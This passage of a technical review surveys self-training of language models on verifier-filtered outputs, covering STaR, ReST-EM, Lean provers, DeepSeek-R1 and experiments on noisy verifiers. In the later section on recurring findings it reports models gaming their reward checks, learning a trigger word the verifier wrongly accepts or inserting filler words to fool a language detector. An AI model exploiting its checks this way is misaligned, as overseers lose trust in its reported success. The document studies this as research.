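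The verifier needs independent information if the model is to learn anything that the original model and the prompts do not determine. Such information is also the only dependable way to discover that a confident answer is wrong. Independence from the training loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verifier to stay useful. A verifier that learns from real tests can change and remain useful, while a fixed verifier can fail once the generator has concentrated on mistakes that the verifier accepts.

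## Training runs with exact checkers

Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers contain information that the generator lacks, and retraining the generator doesn't change them, so training runs that use them test the loop under favourable conditions. These runs can show whether accuracy rises, for how many rounds and with what resources, but not how much of the gain depends on the checker's accuracy, because the checker is the same throughout. Fine-tuning may also teach the model the format of the task, or the habit of reasoning before it answers, and the model might have learned these equally well from outputs selected by a much worse filter. Runs that include a comparison, such as the same training on human solutions, are more informative.

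### Starting from almost no correct answers

Zelikman and colleagues ran the STaR experiments on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The first task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. With only worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy was 89.5%. GPT-J trained to give the sum without writing out the steps reached 76.3%.

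Without hints, the model learned in stages. It did poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Training on the shorter sums raised the pass rate on the next length until correct solutions began to appear in the samples. This happens because the same parameters are used for all problems, an effect the ideal update rule leaves out. The initial model still has to be capable enough for this process to start. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, never began to improve this way, even on arithmetic.

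The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K. The table gives percentages.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy after training to answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy after STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy after STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| Training questions used, without hints | 69.7 | 25.0 |
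| Training questions used, with hints | 86.7 | 28.7 |

GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on the full question set. This comparison somewhat overstates the loop's benefit. GPT-3 was trained to answer directly, so the smaller model made up for the difference in size partly by reasoning before answering. The STaR figures are also the best results obtained on the evaluation questions.

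### Hints for unsolved problems

On CommonsenseQA, the loop without hints was training on 69.7% of the questions when it levelled off. Rationalization is meant to add the remaining questions by marking the correct option in the prompt for each question the model failed.

Giving the model the correct answer as a hint would be an efficient way to sample if the model responded to the hint exactly as probability theory prescribes. The update rule's target is the distribution of the model's solutions given that they end in the right answer, and such a model would draw from that distribution directly. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% would no longer need about 1,000 samples per accepted solution. Real models don't respond this way, and they can write a justification for a given answer that they would never have produced while looking for the answer themselves.

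Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, where the run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer. Hinted solutions made up 8.5% of the training set for CommonsenseQA and 0.5% for GSM8K. A likely reason is that it is easy to write a plausible argument for a marked option, while knowing that the answer to a word problem is 15 doesn't help much in finding the calculation.

Drawing more samples at a higher temperature is an alternative to giving the model hints. Zelikman and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 consistently produced worse models, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. ReST-EM instead samples at 0.7 and avoids hints, because hints caused the same problem in its experiments. Both findings can be right, since ReST-EM used much stronger models, whose varied samples were probably sound more often.

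### How far repeated rounds go

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for the small model and 6.34 for the large one. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points, respectively.

They conclude that the method works better as models grow, but differences of less than a point are weak support for that. When they varied the number of training questions, 4,000 did slightly worse than 2,000. They attributed this to variation between fine-tuning runs, which were too expensive to repeat. It is safer to conclude that the gain did not shrink with model size, even though the larger model had fewer mistakes to correct. The same caution applies to the small advantage they found for three rounds over one round with triple the data.

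The second round of training on APPS lowered accuracy on both the APPS test set and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round, so the model was probably overfitting a small problem set. A better verifier would not have fixed this, because even if the tests accepted only correct programs, the generator would still be training on the same 2,342 problems.

Pass rates rose most on medium and hard questions, which the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. An ideal round would raise every pass rate to 1, so the hardest questions would gain most. The observed pattern looks more like the small-step gradient Z(1 − Z), which is largest when the pass rate Z is 1/2.

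The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original at every k tested, usually with the largest gap at k = 1, so there was no sign that it had become more reliable by narrowing the range of problems it could solve. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples also rose, from 44.02% to 48.82%. Restarting each round from the original model gave similar results on APPS to continuing from the latest one, but substantially better results on HumanEval, which was not part of the training.

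### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics gives the loop its strictest checker and a large supply of problems, since language models can translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.64 million translated statements, plus 140,000 from Lean Workbook, an existing collection. In each round, the current prover wrote 16 proofs per statement, Lean checked them, and one correct proof per solved statement went into the training set. Training restarted from the same base model every round. The first set of proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an earlier prover built on that base model.

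| Round | Translated statements in the pool | Of these, proved so far | Lean Workbook statements proved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 29,700 |
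| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

About 90% of the proofs of translated statements were found in the four rounds in which the pool grew. The five rounds with an unchanged pool added only 90,400 proofs. Retraining accounts for only some of these, because the prover makes 16 new attempts at every unsolved statement each round and would have found some new proofs even without retraining.

Benchmark scores are better evidence of improvement. On miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems in Lean, the final prover solved 57.6% with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 50.0% for the prover that supplied the first proofs. With 25,600 attempts per problem, the scores were 64.7% and 58.5%, so most of the advantage remained.

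Most of the computing went into sampling and checking. Generating the proofs for one round took 6 hours on 64 GPUs, eight times the GPU time of one pass of training. Checking them took 10 hours on 8,000 CPUs. Lean can't check whether a translated statement matches the original problem, so Lin and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check each translation four times and dropped those that passed fewer than half of these checks.

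The number of rounds alone is a poor predictor of how many proofs a run will find. *MPS-Prover* (2025) reports 26 rounds and just over 30,000 proved theorems, from a different pool and with a prover that works step by step. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the developers of the STP system found that expert iteration alone soon levels off because too few attempts succeed. STP also has the model propose new statements that the current prover can only just prove. Like the larger pools in Goedel-Prover, these statements can yield new proofs for the checker to accept.

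Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search …*, took a different approach to the same plateau. Their prover, BFS-Prover-V2, proposes one proof command at a time while a tree search explores the alternatives. It works through about 3 million statements, with about 10 million searches per round. When progress stalls, the current prover solves all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs. The developers discard many of the steps in these proofs and train a fresh copy of a general pretrained model on the rest. Scores drop at first and then pass the previous peak. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 82.4% on miniF2F, compared with 73.0% for its predecessor. The reset changes the data, the filter and the starting parameters at once, so the scores don't show which change ended the plateau.

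Xin and colleagues apply a second filter in addition to Lean's check. They drop steps to which the prover already gives very high probability, since it has little to learn from them, and very improbable steps, which they found were often needlessly complicated. Lean's check stays fixed, but this filter depends on the generator's own probabilities and shifts as the generator changes. Unlike the ideal rule, it also does not preserve proportions, because it excludes the prover's most probable steps from reinforcement.

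### The model's own solutions and other people's

Singh and colleagues compared human and generated solutions as training data, using about 5,000 MATH questions for which PaLM 2-L had found at least one correct solution. Training on one correct generated solution per question, picked at random, gave better results than training on one human solution per question, so correctness is not all that matters. They suggest that generated solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. That fits the update rule, in which an ideal round makes the smallest change that removes the rejected outputs, since fitting somebody else's solutions takes a larger change.

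A model can also learn from another model's solutions. The small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the questions.

In formal mathematics, training a prover on unfamiliar proofs can make it worse. To teach BFS-Prover-V2 about mathematical optimization, Li, Nie and colleagues (*OptProver*, 2026) used language models to translate two textbooks into Lean and fine-tuned the prover on about 40,000 proof steps from them. Its success rate on a new set of optimization problems fell, although every proof step was valid. The new steps were less predictable for the prover, whose perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between) averaged 3.2 on the convex analysis textbook and 2.6 on proofs from its own searches. Removing the least predictable samples reduced the decline but did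 not eliminate it.

Li and colleagues explain that the model learned steps that were correct in form but didn't advance the proof, and these crowded out useful branches of the search. To fix this, they had the model find its own proofs of theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and trained it on those together with the textbook material and about 7,000 translated problems. After further training that penalized unproductive steps, it solved over 55% of the optimization problems. Because of this extra stage, the whole recovery can't be credited to the loop of finding proofs and training on them.

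Training on unfamiliar proofs can also help if the test problems resemble them. When Lin and colleagues added Mathlib's existing proofs to their training data, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 15.6% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems that draw on Mathlib, but fell from 56.6% to 54.1% on miniF2F.

### Using the rejected samples

The basic loop throws away every failed attempt. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the failures in *V-STaR* to train a second model as a verifier. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises a model's probability for the preferred text in each pair relative to the other. The generator still learned only from the correct solutions. At test time, the verifier ranked 64 candidate answers to each problem, and the system returned the top one.

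To measure such a system, they sort N candidates by the verifier's score, from the highest at i = 0 downwards, and let αᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if not. The chance that the top-ranked of k randomly chosen candidates is correct is

best-of-k = [sum over i from 0 to N − k of C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × αᵢ] / C(N, k)

Each term counts the groups of k in which candidate i ranks first. If four candidates, ranked from first to last, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong, best-of-2 is 4/6, or 67%. Pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, which a perfect ranking would achieve.

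With LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models, this system beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Much of the advantage over plain self-training comes from choosing among 64 answers instead of taking one. In a fairer comparison, the same system did better when trained in three rounds of 16 samples per problem than in a single round of 48. This supports ReST-EM's result on spreading samples over several rounds. A fourth round on the programming task added only 0.3 points.

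Hosseini and colleagues also put the verifier inside the loop. They drew 64 programs per problem, ran the tests, and trained the next generator on the eight passing programs that the verifier ranked highest. This brought no substantial gain. The covariance formula suggests that this was because all the ranked programs had already passed, so no ranking could improve on them by the tests' standard. The verifier could only have helped with qualities that the tests miss, and it had learned from labels produced by those same tests. The researchers tried this on one task with one sampling method, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

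Newer systems use failed attempts as input for the next attempt. In Ma, Ma and colleagues' *OProver* (2026), the prover receives its last failed proof, Lean's error messages, and similar proofs that Lean has already accepted, then writes a revised proof. These repairs become training examples. The error messages go directly to the prover and contain far more information than a yes/no verdict.

Repairs can greatly increase the number of accepted outputs on hard problems. Wang and colleagues trained models to write formal specifications in three rounds of expert iteration, allowing up to 8 repairs per attempt in the first two rounds and 16 in the last. Their checks, which included Lean, tests and language-model judges, accepted 4,960 of 12,225 chains of attempts. In the round on LeetCode programming problems, 685 of the 2,268 accepted chains passed on the first try. On one task in the last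 round, which used problems intended for reinforcement learning, only 8 of the 298 accepted chains passed on the first try. Some repaired outputs were rewritten as first attempts before entering the training data, much as STaR deletes its hints.

### Filtering between other training stages

Recent systems often combine filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Each round of OProver first fine-tunes on repairs, then applies reinforcement learning to problems the prover solves only some of the time. The round also adds newly verified proofs to the collection from which OProver retrieves examples. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems solved with 32 samples, each of which may include several repairs.

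| Model | Before the first round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 79.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| 32 billion parameters | 84.7 | 88.1 | 93.3 | – |

The smaller model gained 0.8 points in its second round and 4.8 in its third, whereas gains in the simpler loops shrank steadily. Every round changed the training data, the reinforcement learning and the retrieved examples together, so these figures can't show how much the filtering contributed. When Ma and colleagues tested the finished 8-billion-parameter model without Lean's feedback, its score fell from 91.8% to 87.7%.

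*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known use of this method in a general-purpose model. After a first stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the developers sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. For some prompts, the verifier was another DeepSeek model that compared the response with a reference answer. The developers also removed responses that mixed languages or were hard to read, so the filter selected for style as well as correctness. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. They then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

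The more recent Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 follows the same order of stages. In DeepSeek-R1, as in STaR and ReST-EM, fine-tuning restarted from the base model, so the next model learned from the first stage only through the accepted text. DeepSeek also used this text to train smaller models from other families, which then reasoned far better without undergoing reinforcement learning themselves.

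## Controlled experiments that vary the verifier's accuracy

Several research groups have changed only the verifier, keeping the generator, prompts and training recipe the same. Some use filtered fine-tuning, the loop that the update rule describes. Others use reinforcement learning or preference pairs, which also train the model away from rejected outputs, so the same verifier error can have a different effect.

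### Noise added to a perfect check

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were correct to within 1% for 20.2% of test matrices. This model then computed answers for millions of new matrices, and a verifier with access to the true eigenvalues kept every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. A new transformer was trained only on the accepted answers. This is one round of filtered training, except that the new model starts from scratch.

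Feng and colleagues measure a verifier by

p* = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one with J = 0. In their theory, which covers problems with two possible labels and unlimited data, the new model is always right if the generator's error rate is below p* and always wrong if it is above. The odds rule shows why. At an error rate of exactly p*, half of the accepted labels are correct, and the new model learns whichever label has the majority.

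In the eigenvalue task, a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. With no filter, the new model did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. With that much data, the new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.6 to 0.65. The theory predicts a break-even point close to the generator's error rate, which is about 80% at this tolerance, although Feng and colleagues describe the two as close. The theory fits poorly because an eigenvalue problem has many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one without being a majority. At the break-even point, 28% to 32% of the accepted answers were correct.

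The generator gave one greedy answer per matrix, so the filter could choose only among matrices, not among answers to the same matrix. Under the ideal rule, which treats each prompt separately, this filtering would produce no gain. The improvement must have come from parameters that all matrices share.

In simulations with simple classifiers, results with one weak verifier were best at around 10,000 accepted examples and worse beyond that. One would expect this if extra data remove random error but leave the verifier's bias, as in the regression loop that Yi and colleagues analysed.

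In a second experiment, the generator was a Llama-2 model that summarized news articles. A fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than the generator, but filtering by its probabilities worked no better than choosing summaries at random. Filtering by the generator's own probabilities worked better. The measured values of p* ranked the filters correctly, but the models' skill at writing summaries did not.

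### A strict and a lenient check on the same outputs

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used filtered fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-14B to write complete computer games from a one-paragraph brief. Their strict check starts the game in its engine and rejects it if any file fails to parse or load. Their lenient check only opens the project and quits, which often works even if the scripts are broken. Of 888 games from the initial model, the lenient check accepted 887 and the strict check accepted 73.

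The table gives the share of games that start cleanly on 25 tasks from game types the model never trained on. Each row after the first adds 67 games to the original training set.

| Added training data | Games that start cleanly |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Copies of reference games already in the set | 5.6% |
| Games that passed the lenient check | 8.6% |
| Games that passed the strict check | 13.6% |
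| Games that passed the strict check, written by a later model | 22.4% |

Switching to the lenient check removed the entire gain. Of the 67 games it let through, 54 failed the strict check.

With the strict check, three successive rounds raised the share to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2%, and three repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results. The training set grew in each round, which explains part of the acceleration. But a later model's games are also better training data, even when the number of games is equal and all of them pass the same check (last row of the table). The filter doesn't change the relative proportions of the games it accepts, so a better generator's accepted games can be better in ways the check doesn't measure.

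A game that starts may still be poor, so a judge that played no part in training counted the games that both started and followed the brief. Their number rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100.

### The return on precision

For a finer measurement, Zhou and colleagues used introductory programming problems from APPS. Their Qwen3-4B model solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They built training sets of 1,300 programs that the model had written for other problems. They chose what share of the programs in each set passed every test, and the rest were failed attempts at the same problems. The gains below are averages over 23 training seeds.

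| Precision of the training set | Gain in accuracy, in points | Gain if exactly proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The update rule can explain why the gain rises linearly with precision, but not the precision at which the gain begins. If a round moves the model a fixed fraction of the way towards its training set, the gain should rise linearly with precision and be zero when precision equals the generator's own accuracy on those problems. On held-out problems that the generator solved at least once in eight attempts, about half of its programs were correct. If the training problems were similar, a training set with 25% precision had a smaller share of correct programs than the generator's unfiltered output for the same problems, yet training on it still raised accuracy.

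An earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues clarifies the discrepancy. They trained on programs that all failed at least one test. Accuracy barely changed, at 20.3%, when the programs only had to be free of syntax errors, but rose to 22.5% when they had to pass at least half of the tests. A program that nearly works contains a lot of correct code, and failed programs for unrelated problems probably share few mistakes that could carry over to new problems. Training on the worse failures did reduce the share of problems solved within eight attempts, from 41.5% to 38.3%.

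These results come from one small model and one round of training. The wrong programs were ordinary failed attempts, so the model had no obvious trick to learn from them.

Effects of a point or two are hard to distinguish from noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions, filtered by an answer key or by majority vote. For a single method, the number of problems lost per problem gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds. In a single run, the vote appeared to do less damage than the answer key, but further seeds did not support this. An untrained model, tested twice with one greedy answer per problem, also appeared to lose nine problems and gain six.

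### False positives and false negatives

By the odds rule, a verifier that accepts only correct outputs can reject most of the correct ones without harming the next model. Zhou and colleagues tested this by drawing 48 programs per problem and hiding some of the correct ones, while keeping every training set at 944 programs. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs changed accuracy by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Replacing a quarter of the training programs with failed attempts lowered accuracy by 1.58 points.

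The failed programs did more harm than just taking the place of correct ones. In a rerun, a model trained on 708 correct programs and 236 failed ones scored 2.17 points below one trained on the fully correct set. Training on the 708 correct programs alone reduced the loss to 0.91 points, and adding duplicates to replace the missing programs removed it.

This design understates the harm that false negatives can do. Correct programs were plentiful and the hidden ones were spread evenly across problems, so every problem stayed in the training set. By contrast, a checker that rejects every answer written as a fraction could remove whole problems. Even when rejections are spread evenly, the developer must draw more samples. Still, extra correct answers to the same question seem to add little. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, which uses a self-verifier, training on all accepted solutions did worse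 than training on only the first one for each question.

Sampling more programs did not make up for a weak filter. Drawing 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.62 points when the filter accepted only programs that passed every test. When it accepted only programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, the extra samples added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

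False negatives do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the model learns to avoid the correct outputs that the verifier rejects. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, using one verifier that wrongly rejected 25% of correct programs and another that wrongly accepted 25% of incorrect ones. Both verifiers have J = 0.75. After training, 60.8% of the model's programs were correct with the false negatives and 62.9% with the false positives, compared with 69.6% with an accurate verifier. The small difference between the first two results could be due to chance.

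Rad and colleagues had found false positives more harmful at equal J, and their equation may explain why Zhou and colleagues' results differ. At equal J, it predicts that false positives are more harmful when the generator is right less than half the time, and that false negatives are more harmful when it is right more than half the time. Rad and colleagues' generator started at 12.8% accuracy, while Zhou and colleagues chose problems with pass rates between 25% and 75% and ended above 60%.

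This explanation is probably incomplete. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO with an accurate verifier averaged 48.4% accuracy over six benchmarks. Adding 10% false negatives lowered this to 47.8%, and adding 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8%. The equation predicts nearly equal effects at that accuracy, although the model's accuracy on the training problems may differ from its benchmark average.

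### Test suites with natural gaps

Zhang ran a reinforcement-learning experiment using the errors that a real test suite already makes, rather than injecting errors in a pattern chosen by the experimenter. The experiment trained three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, two of them specialized for code, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One copy of each model earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and another copy earned them for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the criteria in writing before the results existed.

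In the main model, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two copies scored almost the same on held-out problems. The copy trained with the larger test set was 0.20 points ahead, and the upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. That margin is generous because the models gained only about two points from training, and even a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

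The result is compatible with the steady loss from false positives in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. About 15% of the initial model's programs that passed the weak tests failed the larger set. A proportional loss would be about 0.3 points out of two, well within Zhang's uncertainty. The true loss might be smaller, because an audit found that only 48% of the main model's supposedly false rewards went to code that was actually wrong. Many of the others came from faults in the larger test set.

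The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed near 15% over 400 training steps in the main model and did not grow in 800-step runs with the other two models. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. When a wrong and a correct program both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so the reward does not favour either one.

The rate of false positives varied widely across tasks. To identify vulnerable training tasks in advance, Zhang drew only 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests. On the 77 tasks that looked vulnerable, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

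On held-out tasks with similarly weak tests, the copy trained on the weak tests finished 1.60 points behind. Training on weak tests may have done harm limited to tasks of this kind, but the evidence is thin. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the analysis was not preregistered. In the second model, the copy trained on the weak tests finished 1.39 points ahead, and in the third the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

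### Harm that the training prompts do not reveal

A weak verifier can also improve a model on its training prompts while making it worse on new ones. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) found this with models that answer questions about images. For each question, a Gemini model scored four answers without access to the correct answer. The learner then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers with DPO, which V-STaR used to train its verifier, rather than with filtered fine-tuning or GRPO.

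On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 points on held-out ones. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many subjects, Lin tried six combinations of learner and verifier. Average accuracy rose by 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 points on held-out ones.

Verifier errors explain only part of this. When Lin used the true answers to order each pair, the gain was 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on held-out ones. Most of what the model learned did not carry over to new questions, and the verifier's mistakes turned the small held-out gain into a small loss.

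When only the pairs in which the verifier was highly confident about the preferred answer were kept, the average result went from a loss to a gain of 0.98 points, and all six combinations improved. In one combination, the share of preferred answers that were correct rose from 41% to 64%. Selecting pairs by the difference between the two answers' scores did not work, because a large difference can mean that both answers are bad but one is much worse.

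Precision did not predict which combinations would do well without the filter. The combination with the highest precision (78%) lost 2.3 points on held-out questions, while the one with the lowest (31%) gained 0.7. The held-out set had only 200 questions, and Lin ran most combinations with a single seed, so the individual figures are noisy.

### Which findings recur

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 reinforcement-learning studies that the kind of mistake a verifier makes affects training more than how often it makes mistakes. Random mistakes mainly slow progress. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomly flipped verdicts on code, drawing new errors each time a prompt came up. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the verdicts for up to 15% of prompts lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

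Verifier errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

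Systematic false negatives can have a different effect, because the model can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. An OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words, which fooled the language detector. In both cases the verifier's errors mainly delayed learning.

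The survey also finds that different kinds of verifier tend to make different errors. Programs that match answers in mathematics have a precision of at least 99% but miss 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics benchmark, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. For filtered fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, as long as the rejections don't exclude whole problems.

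A more accurate verifier does not always improve training much. One verifier in the survey was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Comparison with the threshold at J = 0

In theory, a generator improves if J is above zero and declines if J is below zero. The table compares this prediction with measurements. The last three rows come from studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey. "Flipped" means that correct and incorrect verdicts were swapped.

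| Experiment | Training method | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient check on games | filtered fine-tuning | about 0 | no change |
| Eigenvalues, no filter | filtered training from scratch | 0 | worse than the generator |
| Eigenvalues, break-even point | filtered training from scratch | 0.33 to 0.46 | equal to the generator |
| Failed programs only | filtered fine-tuning | below 0 | no change, or a gain if they passed half the tests |
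| Half of verdicts flipped, Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 0 | no learning |
| 30% of verdicts flipped, Llama-3.1-8B | reinforcement learning | 0.4 | collapse |
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reinforcement learning | 0 | gain of 21.4 points |

The results from the lenient check on games and the half-flipped verdicts agree with the theory. The other results depart from it in both directions because training also changes a model in ways unrelated to the verdicts. In the eigenvalue task, training a new model on generated answers reduced accuracy, and the filter had to offset that loss before it could produce a gain. In another study from the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of the judged answers were correct, 81% accuracy would correspond to a J of 0.62.

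The random rewards show that training can also help without useful verdicts. One explanation is that GRPO strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, which happen to work well for this model. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60% of the text, and the gains largely disappeared on a more recent test. To separate the verifier's contribution from such effects, an experiment needs a control run with random verdicts and everything else unchanged.

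## Experiments in which the model judges itself, or nothing does

Most of the experiments so far started with a verifier that had outside information, even when the researchers then made it less accurate. Removing that information is a more direct test of whether the verifier must be external. The model can either judge its own outputs or train on them without any judgement.

### Measuring what the filter adds

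Because fine-tuning can help for reasons unrelated to the verdicts, *Mind the Gap* measures the effect of the filter before any retraining. Write A(f) for the average quality of generator f's outputs. The generation-verification gap for a verifier g is

gap(f, g) = A(f reweighted by g's scores) − A(f)

and a self-verifier is the case g = f. This is the gain that the covariance formula gives for one ideal round. Real retraining adds at least this much, minus whatever the new model loses by fitting the accepted outputs imperfectly.

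A generator that is right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point, however good its verifier is. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing each prompt's gap by the room for improvement on that prompt, then averaging over prompts. If filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on one prompt and from 90% to 92% on another, the average gap is 11 points. Filtering achieves 40% of the possible improvement on the first prompt and 20% on the second, so the relative gap is 30%.

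The paper sampled 128 responses per prompt from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had a model judge each response once. In one method, the judge compares the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect", and the filter keeps the top fifth of responses to each question. In another, the judge writes a short justification and gives a score from 1 to 10, and the filter keeps responses that score 8 or more. The table gives results in percentage points for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems.

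| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, reasoned score | Relative gap, reasoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

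With reasoned scores, the relative gap grows with pretraining compute. The paper calls this growth monotonic and suggests that it is linear in the logarithm of compute. The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception in the table, but the trend holds at every step for the Qwen-2, Llama-2 and Yi models. One-word verdicts are much less reliable, and for two of the larger models they would have made the generator worse.

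The paper also concludes that small models cannot improve themselves, naming the smallest Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 models and Llama-2-7B. Its figures are less clear-cut. With one-word verdicts, the small Qwen-2 model has a gap of 3.4 points and Llama-2-7B has a gap of 2.2. Their gaps are close to zero only with reasoned verdicts. All of these gaps may also be slightly too high, because the paper reports results at the best-performing thresholds, which can't be found without the correct answers.

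Asking the same model for a verdict in different ways gave only weakly correlated judgements, so the errors of these checks can be partly independent even though they come from one model. For Qwen-2-7B, the gaps were 4.7 points with one-word verdicts, 2.4 with reasoned yes/no verdicts and 2.0 with reasoned scores. Keeping only responses that passed all three filters raised the gap to 5.5. But combining filters did not make up for a harmful one. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, the gap was still negative, at −5.6, after the two reasoned checks were added to the one-word verdict.

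When one model judged another's responses, the gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger and its mistakes became harder to spot. The gap was not always positive when a small verifier judged a larger generator, so an external model can be a worse judge than the generator itself.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

Self-verification should work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *Mind the Gap* tested this with 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. To check a solution, a model has to confirm that every row, column and quadrant contains the numbers 1 to 4 and that the original digits are still in place.

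Only a few of the largest models benefited. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Llama-3.1-70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%. Two other Llama models with 70 billion parameters had slightly negative gaps, as did many smaller models that could usefully judge their own answers to word problems. The paper's explanation is that pretraining data contain plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus. Self-training depends on whether the particular model has learned to check the answer, which is hard to predict from a problem's theoretical difficulty.

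### Facts the model half knows

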